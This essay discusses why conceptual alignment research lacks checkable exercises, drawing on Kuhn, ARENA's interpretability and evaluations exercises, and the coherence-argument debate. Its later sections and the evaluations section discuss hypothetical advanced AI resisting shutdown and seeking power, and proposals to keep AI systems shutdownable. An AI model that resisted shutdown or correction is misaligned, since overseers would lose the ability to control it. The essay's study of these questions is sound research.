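# Why conceptual and theoretical alignment lacks replicable textbook exercises

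## What is a textbook exercise, and why would a research field need them?

AI alignment is the research field concerned with making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend for them. A newcomer to the field who takes up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network, can re-run a published analysis of a small language model in about a day and check the results against the original. In conceptual alignment, researchers argue about what the problem is and what would count as solving it. Newcomers to this area usually get a reading list and have no comparable way to check whether they have understood it.

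Standard career advice also offers replicable exercises for engineering but not for conceptual research. Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, tells would-be engineers to replicate well-known machine learning papers. This is like implementing a new algorithm "with training wheels", because the learner already knows that the method works and what good performance looks like. For conceptual research, he suggests summarising a researcher's work, or spending about fifty hours reading on a topic and another fifty trying to say something new about it, and he prefaces these suggestions with "I don't really know, sorry". *AI safety technical research*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, likewise points experimenters to paper replications and to ARENA, a London programme built on coding exercises, and points theorists to papers. Yet the same charity's advice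 on learning mathematics says that exercises are the most useful part of a textbook, more so than the explanations, and its advice to theorists includes no equivalent.

### How set problems teach a science

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the physicist turned historian Thomas Kuhn (1962) thought that students learn a theory by doing exercises, though it seems natural to see exercises only as a way to get faster at applying what the text has already taught. In a postscript of 1969, he described a difficulty that most science students will recognise. They read a chapter, feel that they have understood it perfectly, and then cannot do the problems at the end. They usually get unstuck by finding a way to see the new problem as like one they have already solved.

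Newton's second law is f = ma, or force equals mass times acceleration. A student who can recite it still has to identify the force, the mass and the acceleration in an actual situation, and the formula contains no instructions for that. An early exercise might be to find the acceleration of a block on a frictionless slope at an angle θ to the ground. Gravity pulls the block straight down with force mg, but only the part of that force along the slope, mg sin θ, makes it slide. So mg sin θ = ma, and the block accelerates at g sin θ.

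A later problem is the pendulum, a weight swinging on a string of length l. The pendulum is an inclined plane whose tilt keeps changing, though it looks different because nothing slides. When the string makes an angle θ with the vertical, the tiny stretch of arc the weight is travelling along slopes at the same angle. The force along the arc is again mg sin θ, now always directed back towards the lowest point, and the law becomes l(d²θ/dt²) = −g sin θ. For small swings this gives a period of 2π√(l/g), or about two seconds for a string one metre long. The student can check that against the answer in the back of the book or with a stopwatch.

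Kuhn called f = ma a "law-sketch" because the equation the student actually manipulates changes from problem to problem. The student learns to write the right version by seeing how a new problem resembles ones already solved. Kuhn thought researchers work the same way. Galileo saw the pendulum as like a ball rolling down one incline and up another to its starting height. Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's idealised ones, and Daniel Bernoulli then found the speed of water leaving a tank by making the flow resemble Huygens's pendulum.

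An *exemplar*, in Kuhn's sense, is a solved problem that students work through and later use as a model for new problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, researchers use exemplars to find new puzzles, find ways of attacking them, and judge proposed solutions. This shared standard explains how people who trained on the same problems can agree that a piece of work is good without being able to state the rule they are applying. Kuhn thought working scientists were little better than laymen at describing the foundations of their field, but he did not think this harmed their research.

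Kuhn's account rests on historical case studies. *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education* reports that many historians and philosophers of science thought it incorrect. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Toulmin objected that scientists revise their basic ideas far more often, and less dramatically, than Kuhn's contrast between normal and revolutionary periods allows.

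A *preparadigmatic* field is one whose members do not yet share exemplars, methods and standards for a good answer. Kuhn's example was optics before Newton. One school thought light was particles given off by objects, another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and another thought it was an interaction between the medium and something the eye sends out. Writers had no common starting point, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and spent as much effort arguing with rival schools as studying nature. Kuhn admitted in his preface that his contrast between fields with and without a paradigm was too schematic, since each rival school already has something much like a paradigm of its own. A single school of alignment research could therefore have good exercises long before the whole field agreed on anything.

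Kuhn also observed that students in the natural sciences work mainly from textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate study, while students in philosophy, history and the social sciences read original works, meet competing solutions to the same problems, and must eventually weigh those solutions for themselves. A reading list in conceptual alignment offers the second kind of education. This has merits, since Kuhn called scientific training narrow and rigid, and in a young field such training could entrench mistaken ideas. But it also requires readers to judge between rival views before they have learned any standard for doing so.

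None of this requires a printed textbook. According to Kuhn, textbooks became popular only in the early nineteenth century, and before then classics such as Newton's *Principia* served many of the same purposes. Newton's readers could imitate his solved problems, even though the book had no end-of-chapter questions.

### Empirical, theoretical and conceptual work

Some kinds of alignment research offer learners more solved problems than others, because what counts as a result differs between them.

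Empirical alignment work gets its results from experiments on trained models. A typical question is whether a language model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests still refuses them after further training on harmless text. A researcher trains the model on the harmless text, sends it dangerous requests and counts the refusals.

Theoretical alignment work produces definitions, theorems and proofs. One of Rogers-Smith's examples of mathematical research is Scott Garrabrant's work on logical induction. It formalized and proved the claim that a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved so that no efficient betting strategy could win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited stake.

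Conceptual alignment work proceeds by argument, mostly without proof or experiment. For example, researchers ask why, if training produces a system with its own goals, those goals would match the one its developers trained it on. They may use mathematics to tell whether they have solved such a problem, but Rogers-Smith writes that the arguments are rarely watertight and need a lot more judgement.

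Both career guides group mathematical and conceptual research together as "theoretical". Anyone designing exercises has to separate the two, because a reader can check a proof line by line but can't check an argument about hypothetical machines that way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he uses "conceptual" for research that people can't evaluate through experiments or formal methods. He notes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that this category is wider than philosophy.

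Agent foundations straddles the boundary. It studies what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are, and it began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In this literature, an agent is anything that tries to bring about what it wants. The usual mathematical models place the agent outside the world it acts on, as a player sits outside a video game. The player sends in moves and sees what happens, but nothing in the game can alter the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019) starts from the fact that a real system is part of its world. Its model of the world has to fit inside that world. It also has to reason about itself as a physical object, with parts that something could modify and that could work against each other. Building such a system is an engineering problem, but there is also a prior question of what it means to build one.

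The Alignment Forum's introduction to *agent foundations* gives further examples, such as how a mind can think about a world too big for it to take in all at once, and how it can reason without knowing everything that its own beliefs imply. Some researchers think that alignment depends on clearing up these confusions, while others prefer to work on existing systems. Logical induction shows that some of these questions can be turned into mathematics. Formalisation, the step from an informal idea to definitions exact enough to prove things about, is a large part of what a newcomer to agent foundations has to learn. Rogers-Smith lists MIRI's agent foundations work as conceptual, but he lists Garrabrant's logical induction, which also came out of MIRI, as mathematical.

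### Four conditions for an exercise

Kuhn compared everyday research to solving puzzles. A puzzle, in his sense, has an assured solution and rules about what counts as one. Curing cancer or securing a lasting peace may not be a puzzle, however important it is, because there may be no solution. And an artist who arranged the pieces of a jigsaw into a more original picture than the one on the box would not have solved the jigsaw, because the rules require the picture on the box.

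A newcomer who has to learn a research skill needs slightly more than a puzzle. A task works as a textbook exercise if it meets four conditions:

- The task is complete as stated, so the learner need not guess what its author had in mind.
- Somebody already has an answer.
- The learner can check an attempt alone, without the author's help.
- The skill that the task trains is one that researchers in the field use.

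The pendulum problem meets all the criteria, and so does a good replication. Reproducing a known result also trains the skill that employers look for. Both career guides quote a DeepMind hiring test of whether a candidate could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A quiz on who wrote which alignment paper would be complete, answerable and easy to mark, but it would fail because researchers don't make discoveries by remembering authors.

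Learners' ability to check their own answers matters more in alignment than in physics, because so many people study alignment without a teacher. 80,000 Hours recommends self-study to newcomers because it thinks the field is probably too new for university courses, and Rogers-Smith describes conceptual research as especially short of mentors. The answer check, meaning whatever lets a learner confirm that an answer is right, can be a unit test (a small program that runs the learner's code and compares the output with the correct one), a proof, a model solution or an expert's verdict. Experts are scarce, and on some questions they are also unreliable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

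Both guides send mathematically minded newcomers to an assignment that accompanies a lecture by Michael Cohen, then a graduate student at Oxford. The assignment is almost a textbook exercise, but it lacks a practical way for many students to check their answers. Rogers-Smith tells them to email their work to Cohen, who had said he was happy to look at it, but this would not work for a few hundred students.

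Both guides also propose that newcomers try an open problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. The problem calls for the right skill, but it fails as a textbook exercise because nobody had a solution when the guides recommended it. In Kuhn's normal science, a failed attempt is usually blamed on the scientist, not on nature. A learner who fails at an open problem can't tell whether the fault is their own, so they can't judge from the failure how well their training is going.

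A discussion question has no agreed answer, and often no agreement about what a good answer would look like. People can usefully discuss "Would a superhuman AI system resist a shutdown?", but they have no answer key to check their conclusions against. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) makes the same observation about free will and the truth of utilitarianism, but adds that people can judge an argument more easily than its conclusion. So a discussion question may sometimes yield an exercise, if the setter asks for the flaw in a particular argument instead of an answer to the question.

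### The thesis and its two claims

The thesis consists of two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that theoretical and conceptual alignment lack textbook exercises. The second is that this lack shapes the field, because newcomers drift towards the empirical work they can practise.

*Some conceptual alignment research projects*, an early list of suggestions for researchers, includes a request for "as many alignment exercises as possible". The writer adds that he has seen none better than his own, which "aren't great". The shortage has different causes in conceptual and theoretical work. If conceptual research is, as Carlsmith defines it, research that experiments and proofs cannot easily check, then it lacks checkable exercises almost by definition, and the interesting question is whether anyone can devise a partial check. Theorems come with proofs, so the shortage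 in theoretical work is only a historical accident that people can fix by writing problems, as the teachers of the Iliad Intensive, a month-long course in mathematical alignment, did in 2026.

The claim about the field's shape is harder to assess, and Kuhn can be cited on either side. He wrote that a paradigm can insulate a community from socially important problems that cannot be framed as puzzles, and that scientists, unlike engineers and many doctors, can choose problems they expect to solve over more urgent ones. If the urgent questions in alignment are conceptual and the tractable puzzles are empirical, a preference for puzzles would draw people away from the questions that most need them. But in Kuhn's history, exemplars begin as achievements. Someone solves a problem impressively, other researchers take up the solution, and it becomes homework for students only later. On that reading,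 a field lacks exercises mostly because it has too few results, and writing more exercises would not change what people choose to work on.

People also have other reasons to prefer experiments. *AGI safety career advice* recommends that most newcomers prioritize empirical skills, partly because they can begin deep learning research with only first-year undergraduate mathematics. 80,000 Hours reports fewer jobs in theoretical research, and Rogers-Smith warns that theory builds fewer transferable skills and less credibility outside the alignment community. Someone who chose interpretability for the job prospects would probably have chosen it even if agent foundations had many problem books.

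## How does a replication exercise in interpretability or evaluations work?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built in layers, with several attention heads in each layer. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its attention pattern is a set of weights, adding up to one, that set how much it takes from each token.

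An *induction head* is an attention head that helps the model continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a news article has mentioned Michael Jordan, and the word "Michael" comes up again. An induction head attends to the "Jordan" that followed the earlier "Michael", and the model can then predict "Jordan" with confidence. Finding these heads is part of the first full week at ARENA.

### Finding an induction head

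O'Rourke and McDougall, who reported on ARENA's second run, write that much of its interpretability material came from the open-source work of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, the software library that ARENA's learners use to look inside models. The library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* includes a short version of the induction-head experiment. It uses GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, and the learner has to find which of the 144 heads are induction heads.

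The learner first makes a text in which only repetition can help a model predict the next token. They draw 50 tokens at random, then repeat them in the same order. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so patterns learned from English don't help.

The second step is to measure the loss at each position, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A higher loss means a worse prediction. Nanda's code draws from a pool of 9,000 tokens, so no predictor could expect to average below ln 9,000, or about 9.1, on the first 50. The loss falls sharply after the halfway point. The first token of the second copy is still unpredictable because nothing has repeated yet, but the model can predict every token after that from the first copy.

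The falling loss shows that the model detects the repetition, but not which head is responsible. To find that head, the learner has to work out where an induction head would attend. If the positions are numbered from 0 to 99, the token at position 60 is the same as the token at position 10, 50 places back. At position 60, the model has to predict the token at position 61, which will match the one at position 11. A useful head at position 60 therefore attends to position 11, 49 places back. In general, if xᵢ is the token at position i in the second half, then xᵢ = xᵢ₋₅₀, so xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ₋₄₉.

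The third step is to score every head by the average weight it puts on the token 49 places back. A head that spread its attention evenly would score between 1 and 2 per cent, because it would divide its attention among 51 to 100 tokens. In GPT-2 Small, head 5 in layer 5 (counting from zero) scores extremely high. The learner can also plot that head's attention as a grid, where the pattern appears as a diagonal stripe.

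A learner who used 50 instead of 49 would get plausible-looking scores, but they would pick out heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current token, not to the token after it. Unit tests catch this kind of mistake, and ARENA includes them with its exercises. A test could give the learner's scoring function an invented attention pattern with all the weight 49 places back and check that the function returns 1.

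Small errors are easy to make. For example, a comment in Nanda's code describes the diagonal that the code averages as covering only the second half of the text, but the diagonal has 51 entries, and the extra one belongs to the last token of the first half. This can change a head's score by at most 1/51, or about two percentage points, so the finding still holds. A learner can find the discrepancy and resolve it by hand, without asking anybody.

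ARENA gives learners worked solutions as well as tests. The solutions are more helpful to somebody who is stuck, since a failed test doesn't tell a learner what to do instead, but they are also easier to misuse, because copied code passes the tests too. Learners can also check their work against published results. Nanda, in *Induction Mosaic*, mapped the same kind of score for every head in about 40 open models, so a learner can run their code on one of those models and compare. These resources make the exercise feasible for people working alone. Wang, in *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, reports finishing a version in around eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material.

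*Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that *induction head* has two definitions, one based on behaviour and the other on a particular mechanism that researchers worked out in a tiny two-layer model. In that mechanism, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token, and the induction head uses that head's output. A high score shows only where a head attends when tokens repeat, not how it finds the right place. Many people wrongly believe that researchers have established how heads do this in larger models.

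A high score doesn't show that the model relies on the head. To test that, a learner can switch the head off and see what gets worse. In a TransformerLens example, setting one first-layer head's values to zero raises the loss on a sentence from 4.0 to 5.5.

In a longer replication, which ARENA uses as sample material for its final week, the learner studies how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence. In the sentence, John and Mary have gone to a shop, Mary gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to name the recipient, "John". The learner also runs a corrupted sentence in which John gives the milk, so the right answer becomes "Mary". For each sentence, the learner subtracts the model's score for "Mary" from its score for "John", getting 4.28 on the original and −2.74 on the corrupted one.

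The learner then runs the corrupted sentence again, but overwrites the model's internal state at one layer and one position with the state from the original run. If the difference rises back towards 4.28, that state carried the relevant information. The learner repeats this for every layer and position to map where the information sits. In the early layers, it all sits at the one word that differs between the two sentences. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move it to the end, where the model makes its prediction. The learner can compare this map with the published one, cell by cell.

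### Why an evaluations exercise is harder to check

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. In ARENA's evaluations week, participants build a multiple-choice benchmark and test current models on it. They choose a threat they are worried about, write a program that uses a language model to generate questions, and run the questions through Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute.

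Some of this is as easy to check as the induction-head exercise. Code can confirm that every question has the right format and that the program counts the answers correctly. But unit tests can't establish whether the questions measure what they are meant to. Suppose the benchmark is about whether a model would resist being shut down, and a model scores 90 per cent by giving the reassuring answer to 180 of 200 questions. It could get that score because it is disposed to accept shutdown or because the reassuring answer was easy to spot.

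According to ARENA, participants in its eighth run, ARENA 8.0, often felt that the evaluations exercises were less polished than those of earlier weeks and gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted more guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

ARENA could fix part of this by writing better exercises. Problems about statistical significance have textbook answers. For example, if the 200 questions are like a random sample of the questions one might have asked, the 90 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points. But whether a set of questions measures a disposition to resist shutdown is partly a conceptual problem, and an expert's judgement may be the only way to check an answer.

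### From MLAB to ARENA

The format goes back to the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and Lightcone Infrastructure planned the first one for January 2022 as three weeks of intensive training. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Ned Ruggeri, who co-founded a coding school, wrote the curriculum. Redwood ran the bootcamp again that August.

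Participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs. One task was to write BERT, an early language model, from scratch and load the original model's weights into it. The copy will behave like the original only if the code is right, so participants could check their work by comparing the two.

MLAB was unusual in preferring small implementation tasks to reading papers or replicating whole ones. In Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, Shlegeris explains that people learn much faster this way because the feedback loops are much shorter. Someone replicating a whole paper may work for weeks before learning that an early step was wrong.

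Redwood gave out the MLAB curriculum only on request. Callum McDougall founded ARENA on a similar model, but put the exercises online. The curriculum for its second run, in 2023, drew on the MLAB curriculum, a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton, and feedback from the first run. A very large share of it was on interpretability, which O'Rourke and McDougall say was partly because interpretability has good feedback loops and a learner can do it without much prior knowledge or computing power.

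Good exercises also took several rounds of revision. In 2023 participants gave the interpretability material a median of 9 out of 10 for structure, but gave reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for what it does) only 6. O'Rourke and McDougall attribute much of the drop in ratings to the later chapters having been tested less on learners. By 2026 reinforcement learning was the second most popular week. ARENA added the evaluations week only in 2024, so some of the complaints about it may be due to the material being newer rather than to its subject.

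In 2026 ARENA added five sets of exercises on what it calls alignment science. Each set is meant to take a day or two, and the topics include how to interpret models that reason step by step. Other programmes use ARENA's curriculum, including ARBOx, a two-week version in Oxford, and TARA, a part-time course in cities across the Asia-Pacific region.

### What ARENA 8.0 reported

ARENA 8.0 ran in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished. ARENA asked participants to rate their competence out of 10 at the start and the end. It also asked how long they would have needed to learn each week's material to the same standard on their own.

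| Week | Self-rating before | Self-rating after | Estimated weeks of self-study | Participants' favourite part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals (optional) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 8 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Final project and careers | – | – | – | 3 |

(ARENA also gives the second interpretability figure as 6.4.) The self-study estimates add up to 9.6 weeks, for material that the course covers in four. One participant thought that ARENA mattered mainly because "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than because it was faster.

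These large gains are in confidence and may not reflect similar gains in skill. Among the three alignment topics, participants rated themselves highest in evaluations, which they studied in the week they complained of too little feedback on their work. People who can't easily tell when they have gone wrong may well feel more competent than people whose code has just failed a test.

ARENA 8.0's participants were the most academically senior so far, yet at the start they rated themselves lower in reinforcement learning and evaluations than ARENA 7.0's participants had. ARENA's explanation is that many were doctoral students from other fields who were especially aware of what they did not know. That is plausible, but it would mean that the ratings depend on modesty as well as ability. ARENA calls self-assessment "an imperfect mechanism to measure skill improvement".

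ARENA also did not survey a comparison group. Its participants were capable programmers who wanted to work in AI safety, and they would probably have learned something in those five weeks anyway. After the 2023 run, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to measure success in ways other than self-report, such as grading final projects on originality and depth of understanding. Three years later, ARENA's published evidence of its success still comes mostly from surveys.

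Job outcomes would be better evidence, but the figures are small and have no comparison group either. TARA reports that 9 of the 15 graduates it tracked from 2025 got a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. Six ARENA 8.0 participants had full-time jobs in the field lined up by the end of the course, but all six had their offers before it began.

### Are the exercises too tidy?

In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a research manager at MATS, a mentored research programme, argues that ARENA should stop teaching from notebooks. The writer, a former ARENA participant and teaching assistant, calls it "obviously valuable" but objects that the exercises are small and self-contained, with one right answer and tests already written. Researchers, by contrast, have to decide what experiment to run, set up the infrastructure and judge whether a result means anything. In most of ARENA's exercises,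 for example, learners are given the training settings, so they never have to find good ones or work out whether bad settings are why a model isn't learning.

In the induction-head exercise, for example, researchers have already done the hard parts. They suspected that such heads exist, thought of using random tokens to rule out other explanations, and chose a score that would reveal them. Learners only have to work out the offset and write the code.

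The proposal would replace the taught weeks with four one-week research projects, after an introductory week on research tools and working habits. Applicants would already have to know the existing notebooks and would take an automated test to show it.

A former participant agreed in the comments, and said that practice on set problems had not led to significantly better research. They thought that most of the valuable material would fit into a week, and that AI coding agents can now handle much of the detail in the notebooks. For them, the main benefits had been confidence, friendships and contact with researchers. This is one person's experience, but ARENA's own survey offers slight support for it. ARENA 8.0's participants rated themselves 7.9 at finding circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together), which they had practised, but only 6.3 at interpretability as a whole.

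James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, replied that week-long research projects were a good idea but a poor substitute for the course. He expected them to work better than ARENA for people who had already mastered the notebooks. But few people master the notebooks alone, so a programme that required it would struggle to find applicants. He also thought beginners would need more help from teaching assistants if they did open-ended research, and that the field already had many research programmes but relatively few that taught skills.

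A member of ARBOx's staff broadly agreed with these comments and described research projects as a next step after a course like ARENA. Participants had agreed strongly that ARBOx helped them develop technical skills, with an average rating of 9.15 out of 10. The staff member conceded that such self-reports can mislead and said a six-month follow-up was under way.

The two sides also disagreed about signalling. Four people from the two-week course had gone on to elite fellowships, and the proposal's writer suspected that ARENA and ARBOx mostly identify people who would have done well anyway. Hindmarch thought this could equally show that a structured curriculum works. In an unpublished analysis of applicants near the cut-off, ARENA found that attending made a difference, but Hindmarch accepted that this might come from having ARENA on one's CV.

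Nobody in the exchange had data on whether four weeks of exercises or four weeks of projects produces better researchers, and both sides said this would be hard to measure. They disagreed less about the purpose of the exercises than the proposal's title suggests. The proposal would make the notebooks an entry requirement, which implies that people should learn what is in them, and ARENA already ends with a week in which participants replicate a paper or do their own project.

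### Which conditions do these exercises meet?

Finding induction heads meets the first three conditions for a textbook exercise. It is complete as stated, because the instructions specify the text, the model and the score. It has a known answer, which includes head 5 in layer 5. Learners can also check their own attempts, and Wang needed no teacher to reach the answer.

Building a benchmark meets only some of the conditions for a replication exercise. Learners can check whether their programming is correct, but they must choose what to measure without an answer key for which questions are good. They still have to ask someone else to judge the benchmark.

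The proposal's criticism bears on the fourth condition, that the task should train a skill researchers use. Learners who find induction heads practise running an experiment on a model's internals and reading the result, and interpretability researchers do both. Learners can't practise choosing the experiment, because in an exercise that is complete as stated, the author has already chosen it. Similarly, solving the pendulum problem in physics doesn't teach a student which questions in mechanics are worth asking. Physicists learn that later by doing research, yet they still set the problem for students. Coding agents are a more serious challenge to the fourth condition. If an agent can write the scoring function in seconds, the part worth practising is the reasoning about why the offset is 49, which a learner can do on paper.

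## Why is it hard to write an answer key for a conceptual question?

A claim such as "advanced AI systems will resist being shut down" has no proof to serve as its answer key, and nobody can supply another kind of key, perhaps because the field has too few settled results or because its experts disagree about them. Another possible reason is that the skill that matters is choosing the question or the definitions, which the author of an exercise has already done. Marking answers may also take too much of an expert's time, and the evidence may arrive only with AI systems that do not exist yet.

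The *coherence argument* from agent foundations is a good test of these explanations, because it begins with an exercise that learners can check with arithmetic and ends with a question that researchers still dispute. It concludes that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they were maximising expected utility, because any other way of choosing would waste things they care about.

### A money pump with a clean answer

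Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A, and it will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. A trader offers it C, then B, then A. How does it end up?

The agent prefers C to A, so it pays a dollar and takes C. It prefers B to C, so it pays another dollar and takes B. It prefers A to B, so it pays a third dollar and takes A. It now has A again and three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to work by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in the 1950s.

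A second exercise is to show that no utility function fits these preferences. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Here it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent *maximises expected utility* if it always picks the option whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

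Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and did much to popularise the coherence argument, has recommended this kind of practice. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT), quotes a dialogue in which Yudkowsky says that people who want to share his concept of utility would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". His one suggestion was to have people work out, a few dozen times, how to pump money from an agent whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility.

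### An agent that cannot compare its options

A harder version of the exercise drops *completeness*, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, but they might well still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

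Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either. No utility function fits these preferences. If we treated the missing rankings as ties, B would have the same utility as both A and A-minus, but A must have a higher utility than A-minus.

The agent owns A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept again, leaving it with A-minus when it could have kept A. This can happen even if the agent knew from the start that both offers were coming. An agent that tossed a coin at each offer would end up with A-minus a quarter of the time. Its strategy is *dominated*, meaning another available strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley credits this pump to the philosopher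 Ruth Chang.

Unlike an agent with circular preferences, which wants every swap it makes, this agent can refuse either offer without going against any of its preferences. Thornley therefore proposes that it never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent swaps A for B, it turns down A. A-minus is worse than A, so the agent refuses the second offer and keeps B, the album. By its own standards it has lost nothing, because it doesn't consider the album worse than A, the egg and a dollar.

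Under the proof's assumptions, the rule never forces the agent to act against its own preferences. Suppose the agent gave up X and must now pick Y or Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must pick Z. This would be a problem if it considered Z worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up X for a choice between two worse things. The proof assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. It also assumes that the agent's strict preferences are *transitive*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.

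The rule still needed a correction. Suppose someone turns down 40 dollars in favor of a coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing, and loses the toss. A friend then offers them 39 dollars. Under the original rule they would have to refuse, because 39 dollars is worse than the 40 they turned down. When a commenter described a case like this, Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

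### Will advanced AI systems maximise expected utility?

As Thornley reconstructs it, the coherence argument has two premises. The first is that there are theorems which imply that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.

People have used the conclusion to predict that advanced AI will seek power and resist being shut down. It also affects whether developers can hope to keep AI systems shutdownable by giving them incomplete preferences, as Thornley proposes. An agent with a preferential gap between a shorter run and a longer one would have no reason to use resources to avoid a shutdown. The plan would fail if advanced agents tended to close the gaps in their own preferences.

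Thornley denies the premise about theorems. In the best known of the theorems that people cite, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. This doesn't establish whether an agent that violates an axiom will lose anything. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated policies, but its proof assumes complete and transitive preferences. So completeness needs a separate argument, and the main one is the money pump with the egg and the album.

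Some philosophers don't think Thornley's rule is a reasonable way to avoid losses. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality. He holds that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get. An agent following Thornley's rule violates this principle, since it refuses A-minus because of an option that is no longer available. Thornley replies that the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced AI will do, whatever rationality requires. An agent has a good reason to remember what it turned down if doing so helps it avoid losses.

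Replying to Thornley's post, Yudkowsky said that whenever an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed the money pump, since the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule would object. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of an incoherent agent that was not dominated and that differed from a rock, which escapes money pumps only because it has no preferences. Thornley described an agent with the preferences in the egg example, but Yudkowsky wanted to see what it would do in particular situations. They did not agree on what would count as an example.

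Another commenter thought the title was plainly wrong, because theorems about coherent agents exist whether or not their assumptions hold. This is partly a dispute about words, and Thornley said people could use "coherence theorem" for whatever they liked as long as they dropped the false claim. The commenter also asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another person suggested a system for which working out complete preferences would take too much computation, or one that copies human values and inherits their gaps.

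The most developed counterargument came from John Wentworth and David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that a system with incomplete preferences need not pursue a dominated strategy. Nate Soares of MIRI persuaded him otherwise. In the post's example, David and John have to share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. These are the utilities they give to three of the toppings:

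| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. If both changes then happen, David's score goes from 1 to 3 to 2 and John's goes from 2 to 1 to 3, so each ends up one point better off. As a pair, they now have a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

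If one kind of offer comes up more often than the other, the contract could leave one person worse off. So Wentworth and Lorell have each person give up the veto only with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, the pair get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often, and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with gaps like these has an incentive to close them, and that it will then maximise a utility function.

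They also list weaknesses in their argument. David and John look ahead when they sign the contract but never when they trade. They also have to agree about which offers are likely. Thornley focused on the first weakness. An agent that looks ahead at every stage can avoid choosing anything it knows to be worse than an available alternative without rewriting its preferences. The model fits a far-sighted designer choosing the preferences of a short-sighted agent, and human designers could choose to leave gaps in those preferences.

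A weaker version of the coherence argument survives much of this criticism. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that agents face some pressure towards consistency because inconsistency can make them lose things they value. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also concludes that there is some pressure, but that advanced AI need not satisfy the axioms. This weaker claim is more plausible than the original conclusion, but much less useful for prediction unless somebody can estimate how strong the pressure is.

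Wentworth has since published a theorem of the kind Thornley found missing, though for a much simpler world than ours. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. A learner could study the proof as an exercise, but would then have to judge how closely an advanced AI system resembles the theorem's agent.

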